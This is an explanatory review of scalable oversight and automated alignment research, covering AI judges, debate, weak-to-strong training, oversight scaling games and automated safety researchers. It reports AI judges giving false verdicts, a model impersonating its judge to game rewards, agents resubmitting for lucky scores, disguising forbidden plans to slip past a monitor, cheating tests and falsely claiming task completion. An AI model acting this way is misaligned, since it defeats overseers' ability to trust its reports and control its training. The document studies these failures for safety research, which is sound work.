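Developers can also avoid telling a judge what its verdict will be used for. Without the sentence about training, Mythos Preview's rate of false answers fell from 85.6% to 27.8%. The remaining false answers seemed to come mostly from loose readings of the question, such as counting a refusal as compliance with some higher rule. However, a capable model may guess the purpose from the task. It would also be risky to rely on overseers that are honest only when they don't know what is at stake.

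Giving the judge precise criteria and a way to decline also helped. With a stricter definition of following an instruction, Mythos Preview's false answers fell to 6.7%, but it gave no valid answer 75.6% of the time, mostly because it refused. This is an improvement if the developer's software sends refusals to a person rather than counting them as passes. Some judges still gave false answers when they could formally decline, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so in 26.7% of cases.

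### Calibration against human labels

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against known correct answers separately for every model it assesses. Suppose an auditor passes 90% of agent A's runs and 88% of agent B's, so A looks better. People then review a random sample of each agent's runs and find that the auditor is too generous to A by six points and to B by two. The corrected figures are 84% for A and 86% for B, so B is actually better. This method works whether the bias comes from shared mistakes, familiar style or deliberate protection, because the developer only has to measure the bias.

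The correction applies only to averages, and it goes out of date whenever the developer changes the agent or the auditor. People also have to do the checking under the auditor's real working conditions. If they calibrate a self-checking agent on copied examples, or tell a judge that its grades are only practice, they may measure very little bias and then find much more when the system is in use.

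Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Awuni and colleagues' two labellers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, and people can overlook the same things as an AI. Calibration is most reliable for questions a careful person can settle, such as whether an agent deleted a file. When the question is whether a new training method is safe, experts may miss the same problems as the AI, so an auditor could match the human labels perfectly and still be wrong.

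## Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one?

A weaker AI can help supervise a stronger one on tasks with a right answer, though the gains in recent experiments were mostly modest and sometimes vanished. Nobody has shown that this works for open-ended judgements, such as whether a new AI system is safe. A chain of overseers, each checking a slightly more capable system, might work across a larger gap in capability, but each link adds to the risk of failure.

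The AI systems people have most reason to trust are often less capable than the ones that need watching. A developer may have used an older model for a year without trouble, and that model may be too weak to carry out a complicated deception. But if the online shop has such a model check its new coding agent, the old model might not understand a clever repair well enough to see what is wrong with it. A second copy of the new agent would understand the repair, but the shop has no more reason to trust the copy than the original, and the two probably share blind spots.

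### Who oversees the overseer?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "Who guards the guards?", to AI systems that oversee other AI systems. Requiring an overseer for every overseer creates an endless series, while stopping at the most capable AI leaves that AI unchecked.

Armstrong (2008), in *Chaining God*, proposed a series of overseers that starts with humans. People would check an AI simple enough for them to understand, that AI would check a somewhat more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Armstrong admitted that limited humans guiding such an AI "seems ridiculous", but he argued that people are bad at predicting the consequences of a decision and good at judging whether those consequences are acceptable. The AI could therefore work out where a set of moral rules would lead, and people could accept or reject the result.

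LessWrong's *AGI chaining* notes that under this plan, each AI can be only as advanced as its predecessor can understand, and that checking every level slows development. A later proposal, iterated amplification, also starts with people. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and developers then train a stronger AI to match what the person and the AIs achieved together. They repeat the process with the stronger AI as the helper.

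Any such chain needs a safe first AI and, at every step, an overseer that can judge the next system. The second condition may be harder to meet, because safety is harder to verify than capability. At some point, an AI might be able to build its successor but not to tell whether that successor is safe.

### Debate

Debate is one way to make a single step of the chain work. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner.

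Suppose the shop's agent claims that last year's 1,024 invoices total $80,000, and the judge has no time to add them up. A second AI disputes the claim. The agent has to give a total for each half of the invoices, and the judge checks that the two add up to $80,000. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong, so the second AI picks a half with a wrong total and the agent has to split it again. After ten rounds they are arguing about one invoice, which the judge can read.

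According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the 2018 paper proved that this kind of narrowing would let a judge who can do only quick calculations settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But real debaters make mistakes, and an argument about whether an AI is safe doesn't split as neatly as a pile of invoices. A dishonest debater may also produce an argument so tangled that its honest opponent can't point to the flaw.

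In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a short form of debate on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

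Debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where debate failed, researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. Adding a critic can apparently make an overseer less careful. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test its own models in the same way before relying on debate. It could also save money by using a single critique, since further rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts.

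Human judges may gain more from debate than weaker AIs do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about little-known technologies, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others, didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance.

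The human result is encouraging but small in absolute terms, because guessing would give the right answer half the time. People started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start out with a false belief about the topic. The AI judges had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers.

Rhetoric can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or an early claim meant to stick in the reader's mind. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the other side's speeches stayed the same and never pointed out the tricks.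 But researchers planned these tricks in advance, and a debater trained to win might find more effective ones.

Training is therefore a harder test than a one-off debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve math problems, with a weaker model as the judge and no access to the correct answers. Without an opponent, the model being trained learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose.

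Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

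But the critic also learned to win by misleading the judge. With no length limit, it won almost every debate because longer arguments swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which also limits how well it can explain a subtle error. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply fixed much of the problem, so rebuttals may be worth including in training even if they add little to a single verdict.

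### Criticising the critics

Recursive critique is meant to turn a hard judgement into an easier one without two opposing sides. Suppose the shop's agent says its billing repair is safe, and a critic replies that one line will charge customers twice whenever a payment is retried. A second critic says that this line never runs on retried payments. The judge may not be able to assess the whole repair, but it can check whether the line runs on retried payments.

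*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether critiquing an answer is easier than producing one, and whether critiquing a critique is easier still. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, average accuracy was 66.3% for answering, 82.5% for critiquing answers and 90.6% for critiquing critiques. Some of this improvement comes from putting more work into each question. With comparable effort at every stage and a majority vote, accuracy rose from 81.8% for answers to 90.6% for critiques of critiques, so the real advantage looks like about nine points rather than twenty-four.

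A critic may be useful even if it is worse at the task than the system it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model comment on a larger model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The small model could solve 40% of the problems and the larger one 71.7%. After revising its answers, the larger model solved 75%, a gain of only two problems out of 60. On a test of following instructions, with a different pair of models, the score rose much more, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

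Part of that gain probably came from the chance to revise rather than from the advice. When the researchers gave the larger model sixteen tries at each instruction, it succeeded at least once on 77.8% of them without a critic and 90.8% with one. They then took critiques that had led the model to spoil a correct answer, where they could find any, and reused them on its other answers. The model still succeeded at least once on 88.0% of the instructions. But on hard science questions, these bad critiques eliminated the benefit.

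Jin and colleagues also trained the larger model on the weak critic's advice, but kept only the critiques that led to a correct answer. That filter needs an answer key or some other reliable check. For a question such as whether a safety plan will work, the developer would have to decide without one which critiques were good.

### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a small model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. At the shop, a small trusted model might label thousands of transcripts as cheating or harmless, and a more capable auditor would learn from those labels.

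The student may not copy its teacher's mistakes. A large model may already have a good idea of what cheating is from its earlier training, and the labels may mostly show it which idea to apply. Scattered mistakes are harder to learn than the general pattern, but the student can easily learn a consistent mistake, such as always labeling deleted tests as harmless.

The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak teacher and a fully trained strong model that the student covers:

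PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The strong ceiling is the same large model's score when developers train it on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its teacher, and a negative PGR means it scores lower.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a GPT-2-level model to train GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It came close to GPT-3.5's performance when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. The research group EleutherAI later tested several such additions, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of helping consistently. Weak-to-strong training has since become a test problem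 for automated alignment researchers.

A high PGR can correspond to a small improvement. Kenton and colleagues report a PGR of 45% for debate training, using the model trained without a critic as the baseline instead of the weak teacher. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, about two percentage points out of a possible 4.7.

The benefit can also disappear when the student meets unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), weak image classifiers labelled corrupted pictures for a stronger student, which did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. An overseer of frontier AI would constantly face behaviour that its teacher hadn't seen, so this is a serious weakness. Jin and colleagues also mention earlier work in which strong models behaved well on questions the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others.

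In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically that a teacher's usefulness depends on which errors the student can absorb, not just on the teacher's accuracy. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also construct two cases in which all the unlabelled data look identical, yet learning from the same teacher helps in one and harms in the other. Their proofs cover simple linear learners, not large language models, but it is plausible that developers of those models also need at least some trustworthy labels to find out whether the student has improved.

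### Measuring the gap

Most of these experiments test one or a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the odds change as the gap between overseer and opponent grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. A player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

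Equal players each have an expected score of 50%. A player rated 400 points lower has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. They rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent, then compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' replies. They expected models below some level of general ability to be hopeless at a game, and more able models to do steadily better until they played as well as possible, as happens in noughts and crosses.

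The table shows how skill changed as models became more capable, and the predicted chance that oversight succeeds when the target's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. The predictions assume a chain of overseers with the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseer's job | Effect of greater general capability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
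| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate looks far better than the rates in the other three games mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while an overseer who plays randomly almost never wins the other games. That rate is barely better than a coin toss, so it is no reason to trust a weak judge with an important decision.

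In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. Their advantage therefore came from better programming rather than better deception.

The percentages are also extrapolations. The general ratings of the 14 models span only 274 points, so a 400-point gap is larger than any the researchers observed. They assumed that the trends continue in a straight line and that neither side reaches its limit. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current systems.

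### Many small steps or a few large ones?

Engels and colleagues use the term "nested scalable oversight" for a chain in which each AI that passes becomes the overseer of the next. Adding steps makes each one smaller and safer, but it also adds chances to fail, because every step has to succeed.

Their formula shows the trade-off. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill on both sides of the game. Suppose also that the overseer has a 400-point head start in the game, so it beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time.

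| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, but the whole sequence still fails two times out of three. Smaller steps can't raise the chance of success at each step above 91%, because the overseer beats an equal 91% of the time. If equals were evenly matched, each step would succeed at most half the time, and a single large step would be best, even if it were unlikely to succeed.

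Some evidence from training suggests that smaller gaps between models help. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the teacher was closer in size to the student. But a chain of ten steps, each 95% reliable, has only about a 60% chance of succeeding at every step. Raising that chance to 95% would require each step to be about 99.5% reliable.

This calculation assumes that nobody notices a failed step. If people caught 80% of the failures and repeated those steps, the chance of getting through ten steps safely would rise from 60% to about 90%. Independent checks could therefore help more than a better choice of step size. But people would have to recognise failures that the overseer missed, in systems that may be more capable than they are. If they missed one, an unsafe AI would become the next overseer, and its approval of later systems would be very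 weak evidence that they were safe.

### Do games tell us anything about real judgement?

A critic can reasonably object that these games have a known winner, while an overseer judging a plan for making a superintelligence safe may never get a clear result, or may get one too late. The games also used models that researchers had told to be deceptive, and a language model acting as narrator decided who won Wargames. A 10% success rate in such a game therefore doesn't mean a 10% chance of controlling a real system.

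The relative trends may carry over even if the percentages don't. If so, developers have a reason to give overseers tasks at which they improve faster than their opponents as capability grows. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks of this kind in which the overseer also starts with an advantage. That is sensible advice for work that resembles the games, such as looking for planted faults in code.

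The reply is weaker for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers, but on a fuzzy task people may not know which is better. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when there is no objective answer, and they haven't yet tested debate training on such tasks. The methods also have little track record in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

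Researchers could test part of the reply by having models of different strengths judge proposals for past experiments whose results aren't in the models' training data. Stronger models would argue for the proposals that failed as well as those that worked. If weaker judges could still tell which were which as the advocates improved, that would be more reason to expect the trends from games to hold for research. But the test couldn't cover proposals whose flaws nobody has discovered yet.

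## Can AI do the safety research itself?

AI agents can already do useful safety research when a score measures whether an idea has worked. In two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, agents found training methods that beat those of human researchers, although the comparisons favoured the agents. Judging whether a new AI system is safe is different, because no score settles it. Researchers at UK AISI argue that people who delegate that judgement to AI could become confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is scheming.

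### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels examples for a larger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The larger model had to learn which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using only the small model's unreliable labels. Each agent could propose an idea, write the code, train the larger model and send its predictions to a server, which returned a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents also shared their findings on a forum and could copy each other's code.

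To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, which means the larger model did almost as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents had an advantage because they could invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The agents also had much more time. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112. *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have won if they had run as many experiments. That may be right, but one person would need 20 working weeks to put in 800 hours, so the agents would be useful even if they were only faster and cheaper.

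The score of 0.97 is probably also inflated, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out the right answer for an example by changing only that prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

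Other tricks avoided the research problem. On a set of maths questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the larger model choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but some of the tricks also worked on the harder questions they had set aside to test whether a method generalised.

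Trying the agents' methods on new tasks was a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method from the chat data had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made the larger model worse on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the more successful methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, in Anthropic's own training system with Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The method relied on the larger model already distinguishing fairly clearly between better and worse replies, and on Anthropic's data this signal was too weak. The failure shows that a high score on small models may not carry over to a commercial one, but it doesn't show that such methods can't transfer, because the researchers tried only one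 and suspect that they didn't draw the signal out well enough.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the broader job of retraining small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks.

| Alignment failure | What the model does |
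|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
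| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An AI monitor read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

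The score for each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model resists pressure to lie in 40% of cases before training and 85% afterwards, it has closed 45/60, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined these shares across three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. For three benchmarks with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, this is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.6. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the combined score is zero, so an agent can't make up for it with high scores on the others. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

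The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents to test whether the models had really changed or had only become better at the benchmarks the agents could see. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the method had no real effect. Beating an untrained model is an easy test, but the agents couldn't have passed it by practising on the hidden benchmarks.

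The improvements also mostly held up under Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor stages conversations to draw out bad behaviour. They carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The originals had only about two to seven billion parameters, so even the larger models were small by commercial standards. The gains didn't generalise when the agents trained against only one benchmark, so the result depended on people having chosen a varied set of tests.

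The agents fixed each failure separately, but fixing one problem can make another worse. Chen and colleagues addressed this in further runs. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

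This is the closest either experiment came to having one AI align its successor. The training needed only about 2,400 examples, while one published training process for an open model used about 300,000. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the 65% is the best of many attempts on the same Petri audit whose score the agent was trying to improve. Chen and colleagues say the result covers only these ten failures and doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

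### The contest with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score. If an agent's first method damaged the model's mathematical ability, the agent could read the result and adjust the training, whereas a researcher with the same problem got a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. A second attempt might well have fixed some of those ideas.

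The AI result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so chance would raise it even if none of them were better than the human ideas. Suppose every method really closes 50% of the gap, but chance moves each measurement by about five percentage points. The best of 150 measurements would then be around 63%, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be around 55%. Picking the best result probably raised the AI figure by less than this, because the agents' later methods were often better than their early ones. Chen and colleagues accept that picking the best result makes their figure too high, and they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

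A chart published by Anthropic shows the automated researchers closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%. This comparison needs care because the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the AI figure is for the best method in each run. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed around two-thirds of the gap.

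Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to start, but they had still read what experts had published. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents may be very good at adapting and tuning human ideas, which is valuable but doesn't show that they could manage without those ideas.

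An agent costs about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, so the practical case for using agents holds whichever performed better. The researchers suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

### When the agents chase the score

Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 runs, each of which produced one method, for cheating. They confirmed it in 39 runs (2.4%) and excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Some runs included more than one kind of cheating. Only one excluded method had reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

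The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the final check used the same model that was doing the research. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Agents can behave much worse when the score is a poor guide to what people want. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, in which groups of four to six Claude agents made about 200 submissions per run. In one project, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were taking over the AI safety community. AI judges scored each draft. The agents soon found that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it. After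 about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to try something new, altered the scoring and supplied a better draft, but the agents went back to resubmitting.

A second run with a different model ended the same way. The agents were assigned to make a one-sided argument, which may have encouraged this by suggesting that accuracy didn't matter. But open-ended safety research also often lacks a good metric, and an AI judge is an obvious substitute.

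In the most successful of the three projects, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training wouldn't remove it. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score accidentally stopped being useful. They then designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. This is a hopeful sign that agents can do more than raise a score, although three projects are too few to establish when they will.

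In the remaining project, the human researcher knew the task well and thought the run had gone smoothly. Later analysis found that the researcher had missed one agent making more than ten nearly identical submissions to exploit random variation in the score. The run was still productive overall, but the agents' reports became so full of private jargon that people struggled to understand them.

### How honest research could mislead people

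Bowkis and colleagues consider what could happen if developers extended this kind of automation to all of alignment research. In the plan they examine, people first confirm that one AI agent isn't scheming. That agent helps produce the evidence that a slightly more capable agent is safe, the new agent does the same for its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. At first, people set the goals and weigh the evidence. Later, agents also choose what to study, invent the measurements and write the overall safety assessment, while people review the results much as a funding body reviews work it has paid for.

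Bowkis and colleagues worry that this plan could produce research that looks convincing but contains serious mistakes that neither people nor agents have noticed. They set aside the possibilities that an agent sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next system. Because of hidden mistakes, people may release the new system with confidence, whereas they would know not to release it if the research had simply failed.

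Alignment researchers can't safely run the experiment that would best expose such mistakes, which is to release a possibly misaligned superintelligence and see what it does. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin compares the problem to testing a drug. Giving the drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on people. Releasing the superintelligence would be as direct a test as giving the drug to patients, and far more dangerous.

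Researchers therefore have to study substitutes, and someone has to judge what the results mean for the real system. Suppose an agent trains a small model to scheme and builds a detector that catches the scheming 95% of the time. Even if the experiment is faultless, the agent may wrongly conclude that the detector will work on the next generation of AI, where scheming that arises by itself could look quite different from scheming that was trained in deliberately. If human reviewers find the same conclusion natural, they will miss the mistake. Interpreting such results is one of the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks on which human approval is a poor guide to whether the work is correct.

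A mistake of this kind can spread when agents start designing the measurements. If an agent invents a flawed test of honesty and a hundred later studies use its scores to measure improvement, all of them inherit the flaw.

An overall safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is right, as in the earlier example of three tests that share one false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections between studies are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may involve a whole group of papers without appearing in any pair. Connections can also appear suddenly. For instance, if a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once.

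The assessment would be easier to check if it relied on only a few decisive papers. But if an agent selects those papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to find

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why automation would make things worse.

One problem is that the optimisation pressure from training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI research could therefore contain fewer mistakes than human research before review but more afterwards. Suppose 20% of human papers have a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of those, leaving errors in 6% of all papers. If only 10% of AI papers have a serious error but reviewers catch just 20% of those, errors remain in 8%.

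AI can also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small clues, so a test's style might reveal that it is a test, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for that.

AI-written studies are less independent of one another than human ones, because copies of one model share the same training. In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Pfau argues that human science is trustworthy mainly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and less because of individual scientists' good judgement. If a few similar models do most of the research, the field loses much of this protection.

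The amount of research to review is also a problem, especially if reviewers have to hurry. Finally, aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow at all, however long they spend checking them for mistakes.

People would probably learn to distrust AI-written research to some extent and give it less weight. This would slow progress, but it wouldn't prevent false confidence if people still counted the papers as independent. Suppose reviewers trust each paper so little that it raises their odds that a system is safe by only 10%. A hundred such papers would still multiply those odds by nearly 14,000.

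Bowkis and colleagues argue that an automated research programme could produce a disastrously wrong safety assessment, but nobody has yet observed this. They point to errors in current models. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task in 29% of cases. People can catch many errors like these fairly easily today. Bowkis and colleagues predict that they will become harder to catch, which is plausible because agents will be doing work that is harder to check. They also predict that AI's errors will be harder to find than those of human researchers, though the size of the difference is unknown.

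### Where the two papers agree

Chen and colleagues, who ran the August experiment, mostly accept Bowkis and colleagues' argument. They cite it to explain why they chose failures with existing benchmarks, where flawed human judgement is less likely to let a mistake through. They also say that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues count work in which agents improve a score chosen by people as an early stage of automation, when people still make most of the important judgements.

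Chen and colleagues also seem to have made their claims more cautious. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and said that an objective benchmark would determine whether a fix worked. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the text refers to benchmarks or evaluations that people specify in advance.

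The second change matters because a benchmark depends on judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as deception, and AI judges grade some of the answers. Any blind spot in the grader becomes part of the score the agents are trying to raise. People also have to decide whether a model that passes every test of deception will be honest when it runs the online shop's accounts. The agents weren't asked to make that decision in either experiment.

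### Automation collapse

*Automation collapse*, a 2024 post by researchers at UK AISI, argues that even if AI can produce safety methods and tests can show that they work, people who left the rest to AI would still have to establish that the resulting systems are safe.

Suppose an AI invents a new training method for the shop's coding agent. The developer doesn't understand the method but runs 1,000 tests, and the agent never deletes a record it shouldn't. Anyone relying on this result needs a good reason to believe that an unsafe agent would have failed at least one test. They have to consider whether the tests cover the situations that matter, whether the agent could recognise the tests, and whether the AI might have found a method that does well only on tests. The same would be true if a person had invented the method.

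The post calls this a collapse because a plan that seems to let AI solve the problem turns out to be a safety scheme designed by people, with AI filling in the details. Such a scheme may still be worthwhile, because the AI could find a better method much faster than people would. But the whole scheme, including the AI researcher, its tools and the tests, needs the same scrutiny as any other safety scheme.

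The August experiment fits this description. People chose the benchmarks, kept one hidden, wrote the rules for the monitor and decided what would count as damage to a model's abilities. If those choices were poor, the agents' 150 attempts would only have raised the score on a poor test. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

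People could instead study the AI's method directly to try to understand why it should be safe. *Automation collapse* accepts that this avoids the collapse, but says people should decide in advance what evidence they will accept and who will review it. A commenter on the post suspects that the same argument applies here. People would need a reason to think they can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one, and they can't take that reason from the AI whose explanation they are checking. That seems right, and it is close to what Bowkis and colleagues say about human approval.

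The post also recommends asking whether a simpler form of automation would be enough. For example, developers could train one model to rewrite situations until another model misbehaves, instead of letting an AI design an entire research programme. People would design the rewriting procedure and could analyse it more easily. It might also work with weaker models, which are less likely to be dangerous themselves.

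### What could make delegation safer?

Better benchmarks would let agents do more kinds of work safely. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. They would also like to train a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI from those of earlier generations. However, both the tool and the model would have to work from failures that people have already noticed.

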